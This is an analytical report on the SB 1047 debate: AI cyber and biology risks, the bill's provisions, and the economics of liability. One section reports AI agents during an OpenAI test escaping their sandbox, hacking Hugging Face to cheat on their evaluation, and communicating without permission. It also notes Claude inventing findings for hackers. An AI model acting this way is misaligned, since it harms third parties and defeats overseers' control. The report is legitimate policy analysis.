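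### Cyberattacks since November 2025

The evidence about hacking became much stronger after the professors' year ended. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, who it believed worked for the Chinese state, had used its model Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers could not fully rely on it.

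An incident in July 2026 fits the professors' argument better than any other. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models that had fewer safeguards than its public products. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR, a research institute that tests AI models, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

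Nobody had told the agents to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers elsewhere. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and their co-authors had described this kind of behaviour in *Science*. The professors had also warned in the August letter of agents that take "significant actions without human direction". Two years later, OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". But the agents were not trying to destroy anything, and they are not publicly known to have done much lasting damage.

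In May 2024, a group of experts chaired by Bengio found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, one step above "High". Within about two years of the letter, two leading developers had therefore concluded that their newest models' hacking abilities made them too dangerous to release without special restrictions.

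Evidence on industrial systems is more mixed. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes a test in which the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts, compared with 36.2 percent for the best open-weight model. However, Frenos gave the models the information they needed, and some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos also has a commercial interest in alarming results. In a real attack on a Mexican water utility in January 2026, the attackers used Claude to find monitoring systems but never got into the plant's controls.

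Figures on actual crime show no sudden acceleration either. The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average rise of 36 percent a year. It counted about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, a pace that would bring the year's total to about 10,000. That would be 41 percent more than in 2025, only slightly faster growth than before. Some of these attacks involved AI, but no AI system ran any of them from start to finish. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul reported these findings in *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, which draws on an analysis by the Financial Times.

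Extortion cases may be a poor guide to what states can do, because spies have good reason to stay hidden. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that state-backed hackers are using AI to attack with remarkable speed and scale. Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, told the Financial Times that talk of AI acting entirely alone distracts people from attacks that are already happening. His criticism applies only partly to the August letter, because the professors also worried about human misuse.

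### The laboratory trial

In biology, the best experiment so far is evidence against the more alarming claims. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with laboratory work, whereas the studies of 2024 had tested only whether it could help people plan an attack or find information.

They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

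Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

This result is directly relevant to the precautionary ratings of 2025. The participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from the day of its release, both without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. They could also use o3, which had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a virology test. A model can evidently do very well on such a test and still fail to make a beginner competent in the laboratory. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

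AI may still have helped people in the trial. Of those with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, although this difference could be due to chance. The people with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

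So few people finished the core sequence that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. The researchers also left out important parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since users and models will both improve. No comparable published trial seems to have used the models of 2026.

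### Has any event met the bill's definition of critical harm?

No publicly known event has. In each incident of 2025 and 2026, either the harm was too small or nobody has reported that an AI model contributed to it:

| Event | Reported harm | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets | Claude did most of the work |
| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | No access to the plant's controls | Attackers used Claude to find monitoring systems |
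| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Limited private data and stolen credentials | Agents acted without instructions |
| Supermarket freezers in Europe, 2026 | Spoiled food and fires | None reported |
| Binance, 2026 | Theft of $6.3 billion | None reported |

The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, is the only one that clearly exceeds the bill's threshold of $500 million. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, which summarises the same Financial Times analysis, calls it the largest heist in history but does not mention any use of AI in it. The theft might well qualify if investigators found that a model had carried it out with little human supervision, because the bill as passed counts loss of property as well as physical damage.

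In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, the agents acted with little supervision and did things that would probably be crimes if a person did them, which is how the bill describes harm from autonomous models. But the damage was far too small to qualify as that kind of harm, so the intrusion would more likely have counted as a safety incident.

### Why the absence of a catastrophe settles little

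About 28 months passed between the August letter and December 2026. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 10 percent a year throughout this time. The chance of getting through 28 months (2.33 years) without one would still be

0.9^2.33 ≈ 0.78

If the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 1 percent, the probability of two years without one would be about 0.98, compared with 0.78 under the higher estimate. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.78), or about 56 percent. Two years without a catastrophe are therefore only weak evidence that the technology is fairly safe rather than very dangerous.

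The predictions have really been tested for even less time, because nobody thought the models of August 2024 could cause a catastrophe, and developers began applying their stronger biological safeguards only in May 2025. The professors had also predicted what might happen without appropriate precautions, and the leading companies took some precautions. If no terrorist has made a weapon with Claude, the reason may be that Claude is not capable enough, that Anthropic's filters worked, or that very few people try. Mouton and colleagues had already noted how rare biological attacks were before AI.

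This makes the prediction hard to refute, which is a weakness. The professors could have named an ability they expected models to have by a certain date, and readers could then have checked. For the prediction they did make, capability tests and near misses such as the Hugging Face intrusion are better evidence than the number of disasters.

### Would SB 1047 have helped?

The events of 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that the probability of a catastrophe (p in the inequality p × r × L > C) has risen as models have become more dangerous. That alone does not show that Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047, because the bill's value also depends on r, the share of that probability it would have removed beyond what the companies' voluntary safeguards already removed. If a developer already does what the bill would have required, r is close to zero for that developer, however dangerous its models become.

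The Hugging Face intrusion shows how difficult r is to estimate. It happened during an internal test, and the bill's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation". The security measures that the bill required before training were mainly meant to protect the model from outsiders rather than to contain it. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose unreasonable risks of critical harm. A court might have found that OpenAI breached this duty by running the test with such weak isolation, but the threat of a lawsuit would have prevented the intrusion only if OpenAI had seen the danger beforehand. A later California law on frontier models, already in force that July, did not prevent the intrusion.

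The duty to report safety incidents might have made more difference. OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the intrusion and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how serious this was. The bill's 72-hour deadline for telling the Attorney General might have led the team to alert senior staff in May. But the duty applied only if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and in May OpenAI's staff could have decided in good faith that it did not.

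## Was the bill as modest as the letters said?

Bengio and three other professors told California's leaders that SB 1047 was "remarkably light-touch" relative to the risks. They wrote that it had no licensing regime, did not require permission before training or releasing a model, relied on companies' own risk assessments and did not hold companies strictly liable. They added that it applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, that large developers had already promised many of the same measures, and that similar rules in Europe and China were more restrictive.

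These seven claims can be checked against the text of the bill and the foreign rules, unlike the professors' predictions about catastrophe. None is false, but three leave out provisions that made the bill more demanding than a reader of the letter would expect.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had already defended the bill in similar terms in its official analysis of 18 June. It wrote that the requirements were "not onerous", denied that the bill created a licensing regime, and described basic risk assessments as "the bare minimum" Californians should expect.

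### How the text changed

When the professors wrote on 7 August, the bill's current text was the version amended on 3 July. Legislators changed it considerably before passing it at the end of August. The Senate Judiciary Committee had analysed an earlier version, dated 20 March, which was stricter in most respects.

| Provision | 20 March | 3 July (current on 7 August) | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
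| Newly trained models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Same as July |
| Ban on starting to train at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| What the developer had to show | That it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or else safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Audits | As appropriate | Independent, every year from 2028 | Independent, every year from 2026 |
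| Penalties of up to 10 or 30 percent | For any violation | For any violation, from 2026 | Only after harm or an imminent threat, from 2026 |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Only after harm or an imminent threat | No such condition |
| Public price list | Yes | Yes | No |

The bill became milder overall, but its rules on audits and injunctions (court orders to do something or to stop doing it) became stricter in August.

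The July text would also have required developers that sold access to a covered model, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish a uniform price list. The professors did not mention this duty, which is hard to describe as a basic safety measure. Legislators removed it in August.

### Permission to train and release

SB 1047 never created a licensing regime, in which an activity is illegal until an official approves it. The July text required a developer to send its safety protocol to the planned Frontier Model Division before training a covered model, but the division had no power to reject the protocol. The developer also had to certify that it had complied with the bill, but could do so up to 30 days after releasing the model. The division could charge fees and issue guidance, which developers had to consider but did not have to follow. Even under the March version, developers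 judged for themselves whether a model was safe enough to train.

All three versions banned developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March version and the 5 June text also banned them from starting to train a model if there was such a risk, but legislators had dropped the training ban by July.

In August, legislators changed the ban on release in two ways. The July version applied if a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final version applied if it "will cause or materially enable" one, which helped developers because it is harder to prove. But the July ban covered only commercial and public use, while the final ban covered every use except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A company could no longer argue that it was free to use a dangerous model for its own internal research.

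The professors were right that no company needed permission to release a model, but the bill also gave courts some power over releases. Under the July text, a judge could order a developer to shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or if it posed an imminent threat to public safety. The final text allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction for any violation. For example, if a developer had no adequate safety protocol, the state could have asked a judge to stop the release before anyone was hurt.

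### Who would have checked the companies' assessments?

The professors correctly said that the bill relied on "company self-assessments of risk", but they left out the outside check on those assessments. The 5 June text required developers to use third-party auditors only "as appropriate". Later that month, the Assembly committee proposed making third-party checks compulsory, and the 3 July version required every developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor once a year from 2028. This rule was at least five weeks old when the professors sent their letter. Legislators then brought its start forward to 2026.

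The auditors would have reported what the developer had done to comply, any violations they found and how good the company's internal controls were. They would not have decided whether a model was safe; the developer still chose the tests and judged the results. But an outsider would have checked that the company did what it had promised, and under the July text a senior officer also had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. In its analysis of a later bill, the California State Assembly described SB 1047's risk assessments and safeguards as "subject to third-party auditing".

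The professors left out the audits, which is a little surprising because many legislators would have counted them in the bill's favour. They probably did so because they were arguing in this paragraph of the letter that the bill required very little, and a compulsory yearly audit did not fit that argument.

### Which models the bill covered

The $100 million threshold counted only the cost of computing power, at the average market price of renting it in the cloud. Salaries were therefore excluded, and a company could not get below the threshold by using cheap chips of its own. Training also had to use more than 10^26 FLOP, so an expensive but inefficient run might not have qualified.

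The professors' claim that the bill "only applies" to models above $100 million is incomplete because the bill also covered some fine-tuned models. Under the July text, anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model created a new covered model and took on all the duties of a developer, whatever the fine-tuning cost. The final text also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. News reports of a "$10 million threshold" therefore omit the compute requirement. Although every fine-tuned model covered by the bill was built on one that cost over $100 million, the company doing the fine-tuning might have spent far less.

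A copy with less fine-tuning was a "covered model derivative". The person who modified it had no duties under the bill, and the original developer still had to take precautions against critical harm from the copy.

The final text probably contains a drafting error here. Under its literal wording, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP *and* cost more than $10 million. That would leave out nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. Legislators are unlikely to have meant this, because the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications. The July text avoided this problem by defining derivatives by computing power alone.

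Now take three models, and assume that computing power costs the same for all of them:

| Model | Cost | Computing power | Status under the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a new model with published weights | $150 million | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered model |
| B: a modified copy of A | $12 million | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Derivative of A |
| C: a separate new model | $60 million | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Outside the bill |

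Model A passes both thresholds. Its training cost $7.5 million per 10^25 FLOP. At that price, the company behind model B gets about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for its $12 million. The company spent more than the $10 million minimum, but it used only about half the computing power needed to create a new covered model, which would cost $22.5 million, so the developer of A remains responsible for B.

This result depends on the price of computing power. If that price fell 47 percent, $12 million would buy 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the company behind B would reach the threshold. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and their co-authors reported in *Science* that AI chips were improving by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, the price would fall 47 percent in just under two years.

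Model C fails both tests. Even if cheaper chips allowed its developer to exceed 10^26 FLOP for the same $60 million, the model would cost too little to qualify. The whistleblower rules could apply to C only if its developer had also made a covered model. A company with nothing larger than C would have had no duties as a developer under the bill.

### The academics' four-part test

The August letter says very little about when a developer would have to pay for a disaster. In the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, the signatories gave Newsom a test with four conditions, all of which had to hold before a developer owed damages:

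1. The model causes or materially enables mass casualties, $500 million in damage by one of the listed routes, or an equally grave harm.
2. The developer trained the model with more than $100 million and more than 10^26 FLOP.
3. Nobody could have caused the same harm with a search engine, a weak AI model or public information instead.
4. The developer failed to take reasonable care.

This is a good summary of how the final text would have worked in a typical case, but each condition is slightly too simple.

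The first makes the bill look narrower than it was. A developer's duties concerned the risk of critical harm, but the Attorney General could sue over any violation, and the section on remedies did not limit damages to disasters of $500 million. The large penalties did not require a loss of that size either. For example, a developer that neglected the required security could have faced a penalty if thieves stole its model and used it to steal $20 million, far below the threshold for critical harm. Such cases would probably have been rare.

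The second condition leaves out fine-tuned models, for the reasons above. The third is a fair paraphrase of the bill's exclusion for information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But that exclusion concerns information a model gives to people. If an AI agent carried out an attack by itself, a court would have to ask more generally whether the developer's work had materially enabled the harm.

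The fourth condition supports the professors' claim about strict liability, as does the July text, which specified that "reasonable assurance" did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". But the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk came closer to strict liability than the professors implied, because it did not mention whether the developer knew of the risk or had tested for it carefully. This left some room for argument, though a judge would probably have considered what the developer could have known, since it is hard to call a risk unreasonable to take if no sensible person could have detected it.

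### A $700 million attack

Suppose criminals download model B and use it to attack California's electricity grid, causing $700 million in damage. The Attorney General sues the developer of model A under the bill's final text.

The harm is large enough, but it also has to result from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. B meets this condition if it found the weak points and wrote the attack code, but not if the criminals only used it to translate emails. The July text mentioned only precise instructions, so an attack that the model carried out itself would have had to qualify under another heading. The bill also defined critical infrastructure by its importance to California, so an attack on another country's grid would count only if it had serious effects in the state or if a court considered it a comparably grave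 harm.

Model B is a derivative of a covered model, so the case against the developer of model A can continue. If the criminals had used model C, that case would end here, and the victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

The developer of A would then have two arguments about causation. The first is that the criminals could have got the same instructions elsewhere. Model C could count as another source because it is not a covered model, and if it was publicly available and gave ordinary users the same instructions, the exclusion for accessible information would apply. The second is that B became dangerous only through the $12 million modification, for example because another company trained it on a large collection of hacking tools. The state would answer that nobody could have made B without A. A court would have to decide, with little guidance from the bill, whether that was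 enough for A's release to have "materially enabled" the attack.

The last question is whether the developer took reasonable care. The bill required it to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications. The developer would have a strong defence if it had hired skilled hackers to fine-tune the model before release and they had found no serious danger, and a much weaker one if it had tested only the original version, knowing that outsiders would modify the published weights.

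A developer that lost could owe the full $700 million in damages, plus a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of training, which is $15 million in this case. A repeated violation would raise the maximum penalty to $45 million. Only the Attorney General could bring the case under SB 1047, although victims could still sue under other laws.

### The case that the bill was a heavy burden

The example shows why opponents rejected the description "light-touch". A developer could have to defend itself in court over a crime that strangers committed with its model after another company had modified it. It could not pass this risk on to its customers by contract, because the bill made such clauses void. If it had set up a subsidiary to avoid liability unreasonably, a court could make the parent company pay.

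Critics also had reason to complain about vague standards. The meaning of "reasonable assurance" was uncertain, and the bill also required developers to prevent "unreasonable" risks, including risks of unlisted harms of "comparable severity", and to take any other "reasonable measures" that it did not name.

The best evidence for the critics comes from the Assembly committee that supported the bill. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of its model after others had fine-tuned it, writing that "it is not clear that this is possible." According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. OpenAI had also stated that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour, which is 65 million times less text. Yet the original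 developer would have remained responsible until someone fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model. The committee's solution was to let the Frontier Model Division change this threshold from 2027, which would not have helped developers before then.

The penalties in the July text, which the professors were defending when they called the bill light-touch, are another point in the critics' favour. They applied to any violation of the developer's duties from 2026. Although the Attorney General would probably not have asked for that much, the developer of a $150 million model could in theory have faced a penalty of up to $15 million for reporting a safety incident a day late, even if no one had been hurt.

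Supporters had a good answer to some of this. An undated *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, apparently by the bill's backers, points out that reasonable care is an "extremely common legal standard" and that developers could already be sued for failing to take it. The Senate Judiciary Committee had also noted that California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care". On this view, the bill mostly clarified an existing duty by listing what a court should consider. Developers could choose their own methods, did not have to shut down copies outside their control, and were not responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. The academics saw the lack of detailed rules as an advantage because safety methods were changing quickly.

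The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the whole bill and reached a similar view. In *Guide to SB 1047*, he called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

The comparison with existing law is persuasive for damages, at least under the final text, but less so for the rest of the bill. Ordinary negligence law mainly makes a company pay after it has hurt someone. It does not require the company to write a safety plan before it starts work, hire an auditor every year or report incidents within 72 hours. The supporters' argument also fits the July text less well, because "reasonable assurance" was not the familiar standard they were defending. The August amendments brought the bill considerably closer to the professors' description of it.

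The largest companies could probably have afforded to comply even with the July version. The critics had a stronger point about companies that publish their weights, because those companies would have been responsible for later changes to their models that they could not see or undo.

### Had companies already promised to do this?

The professors accurately claimed only that large developers had voluntarily committed to "many" of the measures in SB 1047. The trade publication CIO Dive quoted Wiener making a stronger claim, that the bill asked large AI companies "to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test for catastrophic risks. The Assembly committee found that the required assessments broadly matched what developers said they were already doing.

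One promise that companies made at Seoul went further than the bill. They promised not even to develop a model with intolerable risks, whereas by July SB 1047 prohibited only using or releasing a dangerous one. But the companies decided for themselves which risks were intolerable, while under SB 1047 a court could have ruled a risk unreasonable.

The bill overlapped mostly in testing and safeguards with the commitments some AI developers had signed. For a company that intended to keep those commitments, the bill would mainly have added a yearly audit and the threat of penalties and lawsuits. Developers that had never signed them would have had more to do.

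### Rules in Europe and China

The professors did not name the European and Chinese rules they had in mind. The closest equivalents are the European Union's AI Act, which came into force six days before they wrote, and China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023.

| | SB 1047, final text | EU AI Act | China's Interim Measures |
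|---|---|---|---|
| Models or services covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, and some fine-tuned models | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful, normally above 10^25 FLOP | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China |
| Official check before release | None | None for general-purpose models | Security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion |
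| Testing | For critical harm | For "systemic risks", including tests that simulate attacks | Mainly for illegal or politically forbidden content |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No specific duty | Duty to stop generating illegal content |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No, but the European Commission can evaluate a model | No |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay | Duty to report illegal content |
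| Largest fine for the developer | 10 percent of computing cost, or 30 percent for a repeated violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by other Chinese laws |

The professors were right about China. Companies there have in practice needed approval from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before opening a major chatbot to the public. SB 1047 had no such requirement. But the comparison is not very informative, because a law can be much more restrictive than SB 1047 without doing more to prevent a catastrophe. China's rules mainly control what a chatbot tells people. They require content to reflect "core socialist values" but do not require developers to test whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

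Whether the bill was more modest than the European Union's AI Act depends on the duty. The Act covers many more models because its threshold for extra duties is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the bill's, with no minimum cost. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of 2024 had used about 10^25 FLOP, so some were at or near the European threshold and none reached California's. The Act also restricts many uses of AI that SB 1047 did not cover, such as software that ranks job applicants. European fines can be far larger. A 3 percent fine on a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion, a hundred times the maximum first penalty for our $150 million model.

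For the few models it covered, though, SB 1047 was stricter than the EU's AI Act in several ways. It required a yearly independent audit and a means of shutting a model down, and it let the state attorney general sue for damages after a disaster. The AI Act has none of these provisions, and its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. The European Commission can, however, order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. A company with many AI products would have found Europe more restrictive overall, but one that made a single very large model might have found California stricter.

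### Verdict on the seven claims

| Claim in the August letter | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No licensing regime | Accurate | No version required a licence |
| No permission before training or release | Accurate | Officials could not veto a model in advance, although courts could intervene |
| Reliance on companies' self-assessment | Incomplete | The July text already required yearly independent audits from 2028 |
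| No strict liability | Accurate | A disaster alone did not make the developer liable, although the ban on release left room for argument |
| Only models costing over $100 million | Incomplete | Some fine-tuned models counted too, in July with no minimum cost for the fine-tuning |
| Overlap with voluntary commitments | Accurate | Companies had promised testing and safeguards, but not audits every year or legal penalties |
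| Less restrictive than Europe and China | Incomplete | True of China's controls on release and of Europe's wider scope and higher fines, but not of every duty in the AI Act |

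## Does the academics' argument for liability work?

In the August letter, the four professors defended SB 1047 largely by saying that it required little of companies. The academics who wrote to Newsom in September added an economic argument that companies will be more careful if they have to pay for the serious harm they carelessly cause. This argument is broadly sound, but its boldest claim is wrong, because liability alone would deter some dangerous releases too little and some useful ones too much.

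### The argument in three steps

A developer that releases a model keeps the profit, while strangers may suffer the harm. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect companies to do too much of whatever causes it. In the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, the signatories proposed liability as the remedy:

1. If developers have to pay for harm they could have prevented, they will prevent it where they can.
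2. Commercial pressure rewards companies that release quickly and cut corners, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Liability reduces that disadvantage by making careless companies pay for the results.
3. If liability turns a profitable release into an unprofitable one, "that could only be because the developer itself believes the risk" of catastrophic harm is too high.

The third step was meant to reassure Newsom that liability would never stop a release worth making.

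The academics acknowledged that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already required developers to take reasonable care, so part of the incentive existed without the bill. But the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence law protects people against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. SB 1047 might therefore have covered a cyberattack that cost $500 million but injured nobody and damaged no property, even if existing negligence law did not.

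### Testing the third step with numbers

The simplest case to start with is strict liability, although SB 1047 did not use it. A model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing $50 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $250 million. Two developers are each considering whether to release such a model:

| | Smaller developer | Richer developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $10 billion | Over $50 billion |
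| Expected profit | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected benefit to others | None | $400 million |
| Expected harm | $250 million | $250 million |
| Damages the developer expects to pay | $50 million | $250 million |
| Developer's expected gain | $50 million, so it releases | −$150 million, so it withholds |
| Society's expected gain from a release | −$150 million | $250 million |

The smaller developer can't lose more than the $10 billion it owns, so it expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm and releases a model that does society more harm than good. The richer developer would pay for all the harm and receive only a fifth of the benefit, so it withholds a model that would benefit society overall.

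The second case contradicts the academics' third step. The richer developer thinks the risk is too high, but only compared with its own profit. It could believe that the release would be good for the world and still decide against it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wanted the bill to impose strict liability, made a similar mistake in a Lawfare article about an earlier version of the bill. He argued that if frontier AI creates more social value than social cost, building it "should be profitable". This is true only if developers can charge for most of the value they create. Weil's remedy, which Ramakrishnan quotes, is to subsidise useful AI work with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change decisions about particular abilities. A heavily subsidised developer would still save money by making its model refuse any request that might lead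 to a lawsuit, even if most people asking had good reasons.

The first case also weakens the academics' second step. A rival with $1 billion in assets would expect to pay $5 million for the same danger, a fiftieth of what the richer developer would pay. Liability can therefore favour the companies least able to pay, whether or not they are careful. SB 1047's thresholds would have excluded very small companies, but a company can spend $100 million on training and still own far less than $50 billion.

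Weil recognised this problem in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposed punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to impose some of that liability earlier. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing ruin after one disaster would have little left to lose, so it might take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

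### How negligence changes the result

Under SB 1047, a developer that took reasonable care would not have owed damages for a disaster. This improves both cases, as long as courts can tell careful developers from careless ones.

Suppose the smaller developer could spend $40 million on a precaution that halves the chance of disaster to 0.25 percent. The precaution would prevent $125 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, it would reduce the damages the developer expects to pay from $50 million to $25 million, so the developer would not buy it. Under a negligence rule, the precaution could reduce those damages to zero, saving the developer $50 million, more than the precaution costs.

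Ramakrishnan makes the same point with a developer that owns less than $1 trillion and can release a model in one of two ways. Each has a 1 percent chance of disaster, but the disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer way, because either disaster would bankrupt it. A negligence rule gives it a reason, because extra care might persuade a jury that the developer was not at fault.

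Courts make mistakes, however. Let d be the chance that a court holds a careless developer liable after a disaster, and e the chance that it wrongly holds a careful one liable. The precaution then saves the smaller developer, in millions of dollars,

50d − 25e

If d is 90 percent and e is 10 percent, the saving is $42.5 million and the precaution is still worth buying. If d falls to 80 percent and e rises to 20 percent, the saving is only $35 million and the developer does better by skipping it.

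Whether the richer developer releases the model also depends on e. A court applying a negligence standard can count the $400 million in benefits to others and find the release reasonable. If the developer trusts courts to do so, it expects to owe nothing and releases the model. But if it thinks the chance of a court wrongly blaming it is above 40 percent, it expects to pay more than its $100 million profit and withholds the model. The academics' third step also rules out this possibility, that distrust of courts deters a developer whatever it thinks of the model.

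Scholars also disagree about whether negligence law covers the decision to release a model. Weil argues that under negligence law, courts can only consider whether a company took enough precautions, so it doesn't help when nobody knows a precaution that would work. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing something too dangerous can itself be negligent, and cites a Pennsylvania court that said this about drugs too harmful for anyone to use. SB 1047 largely avoided this dispute by banning unreasonably risky releases.

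### Liability depends on what developers believe

Another weakness is that liability depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If the richer developer believed that the chance of disaster was 0.05 percent instead of 0.5 percent, it would expect to pay only $25 million even under strict liability and would release the model. When several companies have similar models, the most optimistic one is likely to release first. Bengio (2024) raised this worry about open-weight models in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He wanted a democratic process to decide how much risk was acceptable, instead of "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident". The academics, by contrast, reassured Newsom that companies would still make release decisions alone.

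The academics expected liability to encourage research into safety methods. It could also discourage that research, because a company that looks for dangers may create evidence that a plaintiff can use against it. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying in AI, because the companies causing the risks also have most of the expertise needed to understand them.

Insurance might not solve the problem either. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, studied insurance against cyberattacks. Insurers had poor data and judged their customers' security with questionnaires. They mostly set prices by a company's revenue or industry, so companies had little to gain from better security. Lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place during an attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers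 to have even more trouble, because disasters are too rare to provide much data.

SB 1047 was better than the academics' economic argument for it, because the bill partly addressed these objections. It required developers to test their models, publish a safety plan, hire an auditor and report incidents, whether or not they wanted to know about the dangers.

However, SB 1047 could have led companies to copy each other's safety plans. A reader called Neil predicted this in a comment on *In Support of SB 1047*, a blog post by Aaronson, a computer scientist who had spent two years at OpenAI. Doing what everyone else does is a good defence in court, but if the common method fails, every company fails in the same way. Ramakrishnan has suggested a rule that would discourage this. After a catastrophe, a developer would face extra penalties if it had left out a relevant precaution that a comparable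 company was using.

### Open-weight models

The academics' strongest argument for liability concerns open-weight models. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block dangerous users and correct mistakes. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this, so any incentive to be careful has to work before the release.

For example, suppose the 0.5 percent chance of disaster is spread evenly over two years, and the developer discovers the danger after three months. If it can withdraw the model at once, the public faces an eighth of the risk, and the expected harm falls from $250 million to about $31 million. If the weights are already public, the developer can't withdraw the model, and the expected harm stays at $250 million. Bengio gave a real example of an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography.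 The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but nobody could withdraw the model.

But liability is also most likely to deter too much when models are open-weight, because their developers give away much of the benefit. If the richer developer expected only $20 million in profit from publishing its weights, a belief that a court would wrongly blame it more than 8 percent of the time would be enough to make it withhold them, compared with 40 percent in the earlier example. The libertarian magazine Reason predicted that developers would keep their models closed because they feared being held liable for other people's changes. Weil, in an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, accepted that an earlier version of the bill might substantially inhibit open-source work, but thought the danger justified it.

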